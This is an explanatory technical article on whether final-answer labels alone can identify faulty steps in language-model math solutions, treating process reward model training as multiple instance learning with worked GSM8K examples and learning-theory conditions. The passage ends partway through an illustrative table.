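# When Final Answers Can Identify Faulty Reasoning Steps: The Assumptions of Multiple Instance Learning

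## What does it mean to blame a reasoning step using only the final answer?

Large language models solve mathematics problems by writing out steps that end in an answer. Researchers often train a second model, a reward model, to score these solutions, either to pick the best of several attempts or to give the first model feedback while it learns. A process reward model scores each step. People can supply the training labels by marking each step right or wrong, but that is slow and expensive, so many methods use only whether the final answer is right. Learning about steps from that signal is a case of multiple instance learning, a branch of machine learning in which labels belong to groups and the learner has to work out which members account for the group's label.

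Take a problem from GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced. Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and 16 people share them equally. How many does each person get? The answer is 6. Suppose a model writes:

1. Four batches of two dozen make 4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies.
2. Eight dozen is 8 × 12 = 80 cookies.
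3. Each person gets 80 ÷ 16 = 5 cookies. The answer is 5.

A reader can quickly find the mistake. Eight twelves are 96, so line 2 is wrong, and line 3 correctly divides the wrong number. A training program that has only the answer key compares 5 with 6 and records a mismatch, which a mistake in line 1, 2 or 3 could have caused. To narrow down the blame, the program needs other solutions and their answers, or information about arithmetic that it already contains.

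A *step* is one line or paragraph of written reasoning. A *chain* is a problem q followed by steps s₁, …, s_T, the last of which gives the final answer. A *prefix* is the problem together with the first t steps. The *final-answer label* is one bit per chain, recording whether the final answer matches the reference answer. An *outcome reward model* learns from these labels to score whole chains, and a *process reward model* scores each step or prefix. In early papers, the term "process reward model" implied that people had labelled the steps. Here it means any model that outputs such scores, whatever labels it was trained on.

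### Cheap labels and expensive ones

Checking a final answer only requires comparing two strings. Cobbe and colleagues had a model write 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems, then labelled the roughly 750,000 solutions by their final answers, without anyone reading the reasoning.

Labeling individual steps requires people to read the solutions. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) built PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a harder collection than GSM8K. Labelers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. To join the main phase of the project, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions, and they were given more test questions, unannounced, during the work. To make better use of labelers' time, the team mostly showed them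 wrong-answer solutions that the current best reward model had rated highly, so only 14.2% of the solutions in the dataset reach the correct answer.

Having another language model read the steps reduces the labelling effort, but it still takes a lot of computation. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* that labelling the data for one such process reward model, from Alibaba's Qwen team, took more than 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) generated tokens.

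Lightman and colleagues point out that for a correct solution, final-answer labels and step labels carry the same information, that every step is correct. For an incorrect solution, the final answer shows that there is a mistake somewhere, but only the more expensive step labels show where. (Lightman and colleagues note separately that answer checking misgrades solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning.) Knowing where the mistake is matters more as problems get harder, because a model then makes some error in most of its solutions, and learning that one more solution contains an error adds little.

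### What a step score can mean

Papers that call their models process reward models do not all want the same thing from a score.

One reading is *step validity*, meaning that the step itself is sound. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, a 2024 paper on scoring reasoning steps, calls a step valid if it contains no mistake in calculation or logic, and gives a separate redundancy score to steps that are valid but useless. Line 3 of the cookie chain is valid because 80 ÷ 16 is 5.

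Another is an *error-free prefix*, meaning that nothing has gone wrong up to this point. Line 3 now fails because the faulty line 2 comes before it. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a model on labels of this kind in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) adopt the same reading in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*. They note that the label can change only once along a chain, from sound to faulty, because adding steps doesn't remove an earlier error. Their argument excludes chains in which the model notices a mistake and retracts it.

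The remaining reading looks forward and asks how likely the prefix is to lead to a right answer. This quantity is the *success probability* V:

V(q, s₁, …, sₜ) = Pr(final answer is right | q, s₁, …, sₜ),

where a given model writes the rest of the chain. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and estimates it by having a model finish the solution several times from that step. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) states the definition in almost exactly the form above. For the cookie chain, with invented but plausible values of V, the readings come apart like this:

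| Line | Is the step valid? | Is the prefix error-free? | V after this line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 4 × 2 = 8 dozen | yes | yes | 0.9 |
| 2. 8 × 12 = 80 | no | no | 0.2 |
| 3. 80 ÷ 16 = 5 | yes | no | 0 |

V is below 1 after line 1 because the model might still make a mistake, and above 0 after line 2 because the model might catch the mistake and recompute. Both values would change if a different model continued the solution, so V depends on the model as well as the prefix. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) points out that a very capable model can succeed from both good and bad steps, in which case V hardly changes after the bad step.

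In practice the readings also overlap. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators for the first "major mistake", defined as a step that expresses incorrect information or one that the model would have to undo before it could reach the right solution. The second criterion concerns what happens later in the chain, although the label is supposed to describe the chain so far.

Final-answer labels are much more direct evidence about V than about the other two. If a model writes many chains from the same prefix, the share that end in the right answer converges to V, without any assumption about which steps are faulty. In reinforcement learning, the standard name for V is a value function. Cobbe and colleagues accordingly described their model, which they trained to predict the final outcome after every token of a solution, as a "token-level value function". Averaging final outcomes doesn't give the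 middle columns of the table, because inferring validity or an error-free prefix from final answers requires a further assumption that connects faults to wrong answers.

Researchers disagree about which quantity is useful. Setlur and colleagues want a model to find more right answers, and they argue that scoring steps for correctness may not help, since a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps while it looks for an approach. They reward progress, the change in V that a step produces, rather than V itself. In one of their examples, ranking steps by V alone favors a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising prefix over one that raises it by 0.20 from a poorer prefix.

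Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, instead define a process reward model as one that judges whether the current step is correct. They regard a model that predicts future success as a mislabeled value model. The two camps have different uses in mind, and V may well be the better guide for a search. To find the faulty step, though, the target has to be either validity or an error-free prefix, both of which place the first error at the same step.

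### Why evaluation stops at the first error

After a mistake, it is unclear what "correct" should mean for the steps that follow. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a step that computes x = 2 when x should be 3. Later steps may follow the rules of algebra but use the wrong number, and a grader could defend marking them either correct or incorrect. Line 3 of the cookie chain is ambiguous in the same way.

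Annotation projects avoid the question in different ways. Uesato and colleagues label everything from the first major mistake onward as incorrect. In the main phase of PRM800K, the labeler's task ended at the first negative step. Zhang and colleagues delete the steps after the first faulty one from their training data. All three keep the position of the first error. A chain of T steps has 2ᵀ possible patterns of valid and invalid steps but only T + 1 possible positions for the first error, counting "nowhere". Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, build their model as a probability distribution over those T + 1 positions.

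ProcessBench, the benchmark of Zheng and colleagues, tests exactly this. It contains 3,400 chains written by twelve open models of the Qwen and Llama families, on problems from four existing collections:

| Problem set | Level | Chains with an error | Error-free chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | grade school | 207 | 193 |
| MATH | competition | 594 | 406 |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 661 | 339 |
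| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 759 | 241 |

The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and passed an exam before starting. They still hesitated over the harder problems, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Three annotators read each chain. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth and then a fifth, and discarded the chain if no three of the five agreed. This removed about 30% of chains. On Omni-MATH, the first three annotators agreed on only 47.8% of the erroneous chains that were kept, compared with 95.9% of the error-free chains from GSM8K. The benchmark therefore favors faults that experts can agree on, and a model's score on it probably overstates how well the model would do on less clear-cut reasoning.

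Zheng and colleagues also discarded the chains (under 1%) in which the final answer was wrong but the annotators found no error. This is partly why every wrong-answer chain in ProcessBench has a faulty step.

A model's score on each problem set combines two accuracies. On flawed chains, the model has to name the exact step where the first error occurs. On error-free chains, it has to report that there is none. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of the two (elsewhere in machine learning the same name usually refers to precision and recall). The process reward model of Jia and colleagues, for instance, gets 51.2% of flawed chains and 91.7% of error-free chains right on GSM8K, so

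F1 = (2 × 51.2 × 91.7) ÷ (51.2 + 91.7) = 9390.08 ÷ 142.9 ≈ 65.7.

The ordinary average would be about 71.5. F1 uses the harmonic mean because it is closer to the lower score. For example, a model that approves every chain scores 0 and 100, which gives an ordinary average of 50 but an F1 of 0.

The older way to evaluate a process reward model is best-of-N selection, in which the model scores N solutions and the experimenter checks the final answer of the highest-scoring one. This tests a different skill from finding faulty steps. Zhang and colleagues trained models on the same 860,000 chains with two sets of step labels, one derived from estimates of V and the other from a language model that judged the steps. The judge's labels gave the better average F1 on ProcessBench, 46.5 against 40.1, but scored slightly lower in best-of-8 selection, 65.3% against 65.9%. The second gap is too small to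 show which labels are better for picking answers, but the large improvement in finding errors did not improve selection.

### Bags, instances and the question

A standard illustration of multiple instance learning uses key chains. Several people each carry a few keys, and only some of them can get into a certain room. An observer who knows only who can get in has to work out which key opens the door. Each key chain is a *bag* and each key is an *instance*, so the observer has one bit of information per bag and none per instance. If someone cannot get in, none of their keys opens the door. The observer can then rule out the same keys on the chains of people who can get in, which leaves fewer candidates.

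For reasoning, the bag is a chain and the instances are its steps or, as in the work of Jia and colleagues, its prefixes. *Positive* means faulty for both instances and bags, so a wrong-answer chain is a positive bag and a right-answer chain is a negative one. This is the reverse of PRM800K, where "positive" marks a good step. The convention matters because the key-chain reasoning works in only one direction. It relies on the *standard assumption*, which is that one positive instance is enough to make the whole bag positive, while a negative bag has only negative instances. Right-answer chains therefore correspond to the people locked out, and each clears all of its own steps. A *flawed-but-right chain*, which reaches the right answer despite a faulty step, breaks the assumption and wrongly clears that step. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues called such chains false positives, a name that would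 be confusing here because this convention labels them negative.

Suppose a learner has unlimited chains, each with its final-answer label, and no other information about the steps. Under what conditions does only one way of marking the steps as sound or faulty fit all the labels?

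## Which assumptions does multiple instance learning make, and does a reasoning chain fit them?

Whether final-answer labels single out one marking of the steps depends on how the learner may assume instances and bags are related. The usual assumptions come from drug design. A drug molecule works by fitting into a pocket on a larger molecule, such as a protein. It changes shape as parts of it rotate around its bonds, and often only one or a few of its shapes fit. A laboratory test shows whether the molecule binds, but not which shape was responsible. *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles* (Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez, 1997) gave this kind of problem its name. The molecule is the bag and its shapes are the instances.

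They tested their algorithms on musk, a smell that expert judges can recognize and that depends on binding of this sort. One dataset had 92 molecules with 476 shapes, and the other had 102 molecules with 6,598 shapes. Each shape was described by 166 numbers, most of them distances from a central point to the molecule's surface. The best algorithm looked for ranges of these numbers that included at least one shape of every musk molecule and no shape of any other molecule. It predicted the smell correctly for 89% of molecules, while algorithms that treated every shape of a musk molecule as a musk shape did much worse. Nobody knew which shapes bound, however, so they couldn't check whether the algorithm had found the right ones.

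### The standard assumption

Let y(x) be 1 if an instance x is positive and 0 if it is negative, and define y(B) in the same way for a bag B. The model that Dietterich and colleagues used for molecules is then

y(B) = max y(x), taken over all instances x in B.

For reasoning, where positive means faulty, the maximum is 0 exactly when every step is sound, so the formula means that a chain is free of errors if and only if every step is. Jia and colleagues call this the weakest-link principle. Lightman and colleagues use a probabilistic version when they score a solution by the probability that every step is correct, which they calculate as the product of the step probabilities.

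Foulds and Frank point out in *A Review of Multi-Instance Learning Assumptions* that the rule is not symmetric. If "positive" meant sound, the same formula would classify a chain as sound if it contained at least one sound step.

Behind the formula are several assumptions, and a reasoning chain can satisfy some of them without the others:

- *Known rule*: the learner knows in advance how instance labels determine the bag label. Sabato and Tishby (2011), in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, treat each such rule as defining a different learning problem.
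- *Accurate bag labels*: the label that the learner sees is the one the rule produces.
- *Stable instance labels*: an instance has the same label in every bag that contains it.
- *Complete bags*: the bag includes every candidate for the cause. Dietterich and colleagues assume that the learner has all of a molecule's relevant shapes.
- *Sampling*: instances come together in bags in some specified way, for example independently of one another. The formula itself doesn't require this, but some theorems about learning do.

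### Other rules for combining instances

Foulds and Frank describe more general rules and illustrate them with variations on the key-chain puzzle. The last column gives an invented reasoning task for each rule.

| Rule | A bag is positive if it contains | Key-chain version | A reasoning task it would describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | at least one positive instance | one lock | a calculation that any slip ruins |
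| Presence | at least one instance of each required kind | several different locks | a calculation with a final check, where a wrong answer takes both a slip and a botched check |
| Threshold | at least a set number of each required kind | several copies of a lock, each of which uses up a key | a rounded total that survives one minor slip but not three |
| Count | a number of each required kind between a minimum and a maximum | a jailer who also turns away people with too many keys | an answer whose sign flips with one sign error and flips back with a second |

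For the threshold rule, suppose the true total is 405, the answer is the total rounded to the nearest hundred, and each slip adds 20. One slip gives 425 and two give 445, both of which still round to 400. Three give 465, which rounds to 500.

The count rule fits the sign example only if no chain has more than two sign errors, because a third would flip the sign again. It is the only rule in the table under which adding a fault can make a wrong answer right.

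Each rule in the table is a special case of the one below it. Foulds and Frank note that a good learner for a general rule should, in theory, also handle the simpler ones. But the general rules make it harder to identify faulty steps. With a threshold of three, a chain with a right answer may contain two faulty steps, so the right answer no longer shows that any particular step is sound. Solving the key-chain puzzle by elimination requires the standard rule or something close to it.

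The *collective assumption* works differently. All instances contribute equally, and the probability that the bag is positive is the average of the instance probabilities:

Pr(B is positive) = (1/n) × [Pr(x₁ is positive) + … + Pr(xₙ is positive)].

This could describe a forecast based on twenty news reports that each shift the conclusion a little, but it describes arithmetic poorly. If one step in a ten-step chain is definitely wrong and the other nine are definitely sound, the average is 0.1, although the error may well have ruined the answer. Foulds and Frank also describe a weighted version in which some instances count more than others. It comes close to the standard rule if positive instances have very large weights and all others have weights near zero.

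It is hard to tell from bag-level results which rule is correct. Dietterich and colleagues defined the problem using the standard assumption, but Foulds and Frank list several methods that do very well on the musk data without strictly following it. In their survey *Multiple Instance Learning*, Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016) conclude from earlier comparisons that the best method for labeling bags is rarely the best for labeling instances. A reward model that predicts final answers well could therefore be using the wrong rule for steps.

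### Treating steps as instances

A molecule's shapes are alternative versions of one object, and whether one shape fits the pocket doesn't depend on the others. The steps of a reasoning chain are parts of a whole, and a step's label depends on its neighbors, which is a difficulty even before the standard assumption is applied. Foulds and Frank also warn that this assumption may not hold for objects described by their parts.

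The line "Each person gets 80 ÷ 16 = 5 cookies" is correct in a solution to a problem about 80 cookies, but it gives the wrong number per person in the solution to Beth's problem, which has 96. A function of the line's text alone gives it the same label in both solutions, so one of the labels must be wrong, unless a step counts as correct whenever its division is correct.

Annotators must choose a convention for such steps. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, separate *native errors* (miscalculations or bad inferences within a step) from *accumulation errors* (steps that are valid in themselves but rest on a false earlier step). *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, uses a different convention. If an early step wrongly reports a dog's bark, a later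 step that only restates the current reasoning can still count as correct. A later step that uses the bark to choose an answer counts as incorrect and is given the same error type as the original mistake.

Even perfect bag labels cannot show which convention is better for marking the steps that follow a mistake. An accumulation error always traces back to a native error earlier in the chain, so counting accumulation errors as positive never changes the maximum of the step labels. A chain therefore contains an error under one convention exactly when it does under the other.

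Mukherjee and colleagues make step labels more stable by attaching to each step its *premises*, the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify it. A step together with its premises can then have the same validity label wherever it appears. They had language models find the premises and then check steps against those premises alone, which improved the accuracy of error identification by 6 to 16 percentage points. On MATH problems, Llama 3.1 70B found about 97% of the true premises, but about 30% of the steps it listed were not premises. Final answers also don't supply the premises, which come from a model that can already read mathematics.

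### Treating prefixes as instances

Jia and colleagues attach the entire history instead, so their instances are prefixes. Prefix labels can change only from sound to faulty, which makes them monotonic:

y(first t + 1 steps) ≥ y(first t steps).

The largest label in the chain is therefore the last one, and the last prefix is the chain itself. So

y(chain) = y(all T steps) = max y(first t steps), taken over t = 1, …, T,

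which is the standard assumption. For the original cookie chain, the prefix labels are 0, 1, 1 and the maximum is 1. The rule holds by definition here, so no chain could violate it as long as the bag label means "contains an error" and nothing gets retracted. Instance labels are stable too, because a prefix contains everything that its label depends on.

The drawback is that instances repeat less often. The locksmith can learn by comparing keychains because the same key is on several of them. A short step such as "8 × 12 = 96" may likewise appear in thousands of solutions, but a long prefix rarely recurs word for word unless a researcher deliberately samples several continuations from it. Right-answer chains can then directly clear few of the prefixes in wrong-answer chains, so the learner has to generalize from similar prefixes. Its success depends on which prefixes it treats as similar.

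Prefixes are also nested, so the last one contains all the others and is enough to determine the bag label. A model could give every earlier prefix a score of 0, judge only the complete chain, and still match every bag label. The maximum rule doesn't penalize this, and Jia and colleagues' model moved toward this behavior when they trained with the maximum directly.

Monotonic labels also require that the chain never retracts anything. If a model writes "8 × 12 = 80", notices the mistake and recomputes, the text still contains an error but its final argument does not. Jia and colleagues suggest replacing the prefix with a *reasoning state*, a graph of the premises and conclusions the model has not retracted, with arrows showing what follows from what. Adding to the graph cannot remove an error, but deleting a retracted conclusion can, so the label may fall from 1 to 0. The label of the finished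 argument is therefore the label of the final state, rather than the maximum over all earlier states. They present this as a conceptual extension and do not test it.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) handles corrected mistakes differently. Its method samples several continuations from a prefix and has a language model check whether a later step explicitly corrects an earlier one. If so, that continuation counts as a failure for the corrected step, even though its final answer is right. One chain can then be a success for some of its steps and a failure for others, so the bag no longer has a single label. Here too, the extra information comes from a language model's reading of the steps.

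### How instances come together in a bag

According to Carbonneau and colleagues, most multiple instance methods assume, often implicitly, that instances are drawn independently. Sabato and Tishby consider this implausible whenever a bag describes a complex object, and they allow any distribution over whole bags. This more general assumption is necessary for reasoning chains because a language model writes each step in response to the steps before it.

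The dependence can mislead a learner, as Carbonneau and colleagues describe for other data. Shapes of the same molecule resemble each other, so an algorithm may learn to recognize molecules instead of the shapes that bind. Steps in a chain similarly all address the same problem. If a model usually fails on problems about conditional probability, a learner can recognize the topic and predict that many of the model's answers are wrong, without finding any faulty steps.

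A learner can also misclassify a harmless instance that often appears with a faulty one. Suppose a model tends to misapply a formula right after writing "Let r be the common ratio." That sentence is harmless, but it will appear in many wrong-answer chains, so the learner may label it faulty along with the actual mistake. The learner can correct this only if the sentence also appears in enough right-answer chains.

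### Containing an error and having a wrong answer

The standard assumption concerns a logical label, whether the chain contains an error. A training program with an answer key observes something else, whether the final answer is wrong. The two labels usually agree, but a small change to the cookie example separates them. Suppose another solution to Beth's problem reads:

1. Four batches of two dozen make 4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies.
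2. Eight dozen is 8 × 12 = 80 cookies.
3. Each person gets 80 ÷ 16 = 6 cookies. The answer is 6.

Lines 2 and 3 are both wrong, so the chain's logical label is 1, but its final-answer label is 0 because the errors cancel. Under the standard assumption, a final-answer label of 0 implies that all three lines are sound. The original chain has the same first two lines and ends with 80 ÷ 16 = 5. A learner that treats those two lines as sound will attribute the original chain's error to the last line, even though its arithmetic is correct. Treating prefixes as instances leads to the same mistake, because the new chain's label implies that the prefix ending at line 2 is sound.

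The opposite mismatch, a wrong answer without a faulty step, seems to be much rarer, since ProcessBench found few such chains to discard. It could arise when every written line is true but the solution omits a case it should have considered. The bag is then incomplete in Dietterich and colleagues' sense, because the fault lies in a missing line.

More careful grading of answers doesn't show whether the reasoning is correct. For the musk data, Dietterich and colleagues kept only compounds that appeared in at least two publications and on which all published judgments agreed, which made the labels more reliable evidence of what they wanted to predict. On GSM8K, every answer is an integer, so exact comparison already labels answers almost perfectly. Uesato and colleagues therefore measured reasoning separately by having people look for incorrect steps in solutions whose final answers were right.

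Lightman and colleagues compared the two bag labels directly. They trained two series of small reward models on identical sets of solutions, with up to 200 per problem and one label per solution. In one series the label came from the final answer, and in the other it came from their large process reward model, which judged the solution by its steps. The second series was noticeably better at picking solutions with right answers, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to better labels for chains that reach the right answer through faulty steps. They consider the large model's labels the more relevant baseline for outcome supervision because MATH probably exaggerates how often such chains occur. However, the final-answer series is the relevant one for learning from an answer key alone, because the large model was trained on human step labels and its own labels carried some of that information.

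Jia and colleagues also use both kinds of label. Their main experiments use final answers. To compare pooling functions, the rules that combine instance scores into a bag score, they instead built a set of 30,000 chains from PRM800K. They labeled each chain by whether human annotators had found an error in it and discarded the positions of the errors. The standard assumption holds for these labels, so the comparison is a clean test of multiple instance learning. But someone had to read the reasoning to produce the labels, so the results do not carry over directly to training from an answer key.

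Jia and colleagues treat chains with faulty steps but correct answers as label noise. Carbonneau and colleagues describe the same problem in image collections, where a picture of a house may contain flowers but not be tagged as a picture of flowers. An alternative is to treat the labels as accurate and replace the standard assumption with a threshold or count rule. Neither approach fits reasoning chains well. Many guarantees for noisy labels assume that mistakes occur at random, but a pair of sign errors cancels every time it occurs in the same calculation. A threshold or count rule could represent that regularity, but the learner would have to know in advance which faults leave the answer correct, and this varies from problem to problem.

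## When do group labels determine which members are faulty?

Sometimes several ways of labeling the instances fit the bag labels equally well, no matter how many bags are collected. Sabato and Tishby give a simple case in which every bag contains both a positive and a negative instance, so every bag is positive. Swapping the positive and negative labels on the instances would leave every bag label unchanged, so the bag labels can't determine which instances are positive.

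Negative bags don't always determine which members make a bag positive. Doran and Ray (2014), in *Learning Instance Concepts from Multiple-Instance Data with Bags as Distributions*, imagine a learner that receives photographs labeled by whether they contain a spoon. In these photographs, spoons and forks appear only together, so a spoon detector and a fork detector would both match every label. More photographs of the same sort wouldn't help, but a photograph of a fork without a spoon would rule out the fork detector.

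The same thing can happen in reasoning. Suppose a model working on triangle problems writes "Let M be the midpoint of BC" and "AM is perpendicular to BC" only together, and only in chains that end in wrong answers. The first line is harmless, but the second is a mistake because it is false unless AB = AC. The final answers are consistent with either line being faulty, or both. A reader can immediately identify the second line as the mistake, but only by using knowledge of geometry.

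### Independent instances

In 1998, Avrim Blum and Adam Kalai proved a positive result for bags whose instances are all drawn independently from a single distribution. Under that assumption, whether a fork appears in a photograph doesn't depend on what else is there, so forks and spoons can't be correlated.

Their proof turns the problem into learning from noisy labels. Each bag contributes one instance, which is given the bag's label. A negative label is always correct because negative bags contain only negative instances, but a positive label may be wrong because a different instance may have made the bag positive. This is called *one-sided label noise*. As Sabato and Tishby state the theorem, any class of rules that an efficient algorithm can learn despite random one-sided noise can also be learned efficiently from bags of independent instances. "Learn" here means *probably approximately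 correct* (PAC) learning, in which an algorithm given enough examples has a high probability of finding a rule with a low error rate.

To calculate the amount of noise, suppose each bag has r instances and each instance is independently sound with probability p. A sound instance is in a negative bag exactly when the other r − 1 instances are also sound, which has probability pʳ⁻¹. For chains of ten steps with 5% of steps faulty, this is 0.95⁹, or about 0.63. The other 37% of sound steps would be mislabeled as positive. Every sound step has the same chance of being mislabeled, so the noise is purely random.

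Real reasoning chains violate this independence assumption. If their steps were independent, a line about cookies would be as likely in a geometry solution as in a solution to Beth's problem. Even the molecules that inspired multiple instance learning violate the assumption, since different molecules have different shapes.

### The coverage condition

Doran and Ray replaced independence with a much weaker requirement, and extended the theory in a longer paper, *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions* (2016). They let each bag have its own distribution over instances. To produce a training example, they draw a bag, draw one instance x from it, and attach the bag's label. The central quantity is

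c(x) = Pr(the bag is positive | the instance drawn is x).

They require two things of it, for some constant γ greater than 0:

- If x is faulty, c(x) = 1, because faulty instances never occur in negative bags.
- If x is sound, c(x) ≤ 1 − γ, so at least a fraction γ of its appearances are in negative bags.

The *coverage constant* γ is a lower bound on how often a group containing a given negative instance is labeled negative. In the photographs, the fork is negative but has c = 1, meaning every photograph that contains it is positive, so no positive γ works. With independent instances, γ = pʳ⁻¹, as calculated above.

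With unlimited data, these conditions determine every label. The learner can measure c(x) for each instance that occurs, and x is faulty exactly when c(x) = 1. Because each example uses only one instance from its bag, the steps of a chain may depend on each other in any way that keeps c(x) below 1 for sound instances.

Doran and Ray's Theorem 1 says how much data is enough. Suppose the true labeling belongs to a known class of rules with *VC dimension* d, a standard measure of how flexible the class is. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, a learner can find a rule that mislabels at most a fraction ε of instances, using a number of examples of order

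(1/(εγ)) × (d log(1/(εγ)) + log(1/δ)).

The proof again treats the bag labels as noisy instance labels. Negative labels are always correct, and a sound instance gets a positive label with probability at most 1 − γ. Unlike in Blum and Kalai's setting, this probability can vary between instances. A 2012 theorem by H. U. Simon covers such noise, as long as its rate stays below some limit less than 1. The learner uses a strategy called *minimum one-sided disagreement*. Among the rules that classify every negatively labeled example as sound, it chooses the one that classifies the most positively labeled examples as faulty.

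This is a statistical version of the elimination in the key-chain puzzle. Suppose a rule marks some sound instances as faulty, and these instances make up a fraction ε of all draws. Each new example then has a probability of at least εγ of being one of them with a negative label, which eliminates the rule. Elimination therefore takes about 1/(εγ) examples on average. The preference for marking positively labeled examples as faulty keeps the learner from calling everything sound.

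Under the theorem, a positive bag with no faulty instance does no harm beyond making γ smaller, provided its members also appear in enough negative bags. But a negative bag that contains a faulty instance, such as a chain that reaches the right answer despite a flawed step, violates the first condition and forces the learner to label that instance as not faulty.

The bound also doesn't account for computing time. Doran and Ray note that finding the rule with minimum one-sided disagreement is NP-hard for some classes, so a learner might have enough examples but no practical way to use them.

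### Ranking is easier than classifying

A simpler method is to copy each bag's label onto its instances and train an ordinary classifier on the result. This labels every step of a wrong-answer chain as faulty, including the sound ones. But a classifier that learns to predict these labels estimates c(x), which is 1 for faulty instances and at most 1 − γ for sound ones. If every estimate is off by less than γ/2, every faulty instance scores above 1 − γ/2 and every sound one scores below it, so the ranking is perfect.

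Theorem 2 of Doran and Ray makes this precise. Ranking quality is usually measured by *AUC*, the probability that a random faulty instance scores higher than a random sound one. If the class of scoring functions can represent c, ordinary training achieves an AUC of at least 1 − ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, using a number of examples of order

(1/(εγp)⁴) × (D log(1/(εγp)) + log(1/δ)).

Here p is the smaller of the proportions of faulty and sound instances, and D is the *pseudo-dimension*, the counterpart of VC dimension for functions with numerical outputs. Ignoring the logarithms, halving γ multiplies this bound by 16, compared with 2 for the bound in Theorem 1. Both are upper bounds, so the actual values may be lower.

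Turning the ranking into labels requires a cutoff. A cutoff of 1 − γ/2 would work, but γ is usually unknown, and the natural choice of 0.5 can fail badly. Doran and Ray showed this with simulated points, about half of them positive. They gave 90% of the negative points a positive label, which corresponds to γ = 0.1. With enough data, a standard linear classifier reached an AUC of 0.95, but its accuracy never exceeded 50.2%. It classified nearly every point as positive because even a negative point was more likely than not to have a positive label.

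Doran and Ray later tested the copying method on 45 real datasets of photographs, newsgroup posts and birdsong, all of which had instance labels for checking the results. It had the best average rank of five methods for instance AUC, although the other four were designed for multiple instance learning. But the results varied a lot. On one newsgroup dataset its AUC was 0.454, worse than guessing, while three of the specialized methods scored above 0.9.

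Finding the first faulty step requires a cutoff, because every chain has a highest-scoring step, even one without errors. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, three of the competing methods produced numerical scores, and the team chose each cutoff by maximizing F1 on the MATH portion of ProcessBench. The cutoffs therefore depended on human labels of first errors, even when the training data had no such labels.

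### What the conditions mean for a chain

For reasoning chains, c(x) is closely related to the success probability V. Suppose one model writes all the chains, and each chain's final-answer label is copied onto all its prefixes. Among the copies of a prefix x, the fraction labeled positive is the fraction of chains beginning with x that end in a wrong answer. With unlimited chains, this gives

c(x) = 1 − V(x).

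The two conditions become:

- V(x) = 0 for every prefix that contains an error.
- V(x) ≥ γ for every prefix that does not.

Doran and Ray's sampling scheme draws one instance per bag, so each prefix of a 20-step chain is half as likely to be drawn as each prefix of a 10-step chain. If wrong-answer chains tend to be longer, this weighting makes c(x) a little lower than 1 − V(x). It can't make a zero success probability positive, and if no chain has more than N steps, it can't reduce a positive one by more than a factor of N. It can therefore change the value of γ but not whether a positive γ exists.

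Under the two conditions, a prefix is error-free exactly when the model has some chance of finishing correctly from it. This connects faults to wrong answers, which V alone does not do. The canceling errors in the cookie problem violate the first condition, because a flawed prefix there leads to the right answer.

The second condition depends on how capable the model is. If a model never solves a problem, V is 0 for every prefix of every chain it writes on that problem, so its good opening steps have the same V as its bad ones. The last prefix of a complete chain includes the answer, so its V is either 0 or 1. A chain of true statements that ends in a wrong answer would therefore violate the second condition unless the wrong answer itself counts as an error.

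Jia and colleagues introduce what looks like a different condition, the *M-Assumption*. Take any set S of sound instances, and consider the bags that contain at least one member of S. The assumption is that the positive bags among them are at most M times as probable as the negative ones, for some fixed M. If S contains a single prefix x, these bags are the chains that begin with x, and the condition is

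(1 − V(x)) / V(x) ≤ M, or equivalently V(x) ≥ 1/(1 + M).

This is the coverage condition with γ = 1/(1 + M). Each chain counts once, whatever its length, so the M-Assumption uses V rather than the reweighted version. Larger sets add no further restriction, because the chains that contain a member of S can be grouped by their shortest prefix in S. The ratio is at most M within each group, so it is at most M overall.

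The other condition, V = 0 for flawed prefixes, follows from the standard assumption, which Jia and colleagues also make. Using both assumptions, they prove that, given a suitable setting, only the true instance labels minimize the expected loss of their training method, except that labels may differ on instances with zero probability.

The M-Assumption has been described as mild, which is fair for problems that the model solves regularly, since M = 9 allows V to be as low as 0.1. But the same M has to work for every sound prefix of every problem. If the model succeeds from some sound prefix only once in 10,000 attempts, M must be at least 9,999, and if it never succeeds, no M is large enough.

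Here is an invented example in which a model writes 1,000 solutions to Beth's problem. Assume that the fractions are the true probabilities.

| Prefix | Contains an error? | Chains | Right answers | V | c = 1 − V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "4 × 2 = 8 dozen" | no | 900 | 720 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| B: A, then "8 × 12 = 96" | no | 800 | 720 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| C: A, then "8 × 12 = 80" | yes | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
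| D: "Let x be each person's share" | no | 80 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| E: "The total is 24 + 24 + 24 + 24" | no | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| F: E, then "which is 86" | yes | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

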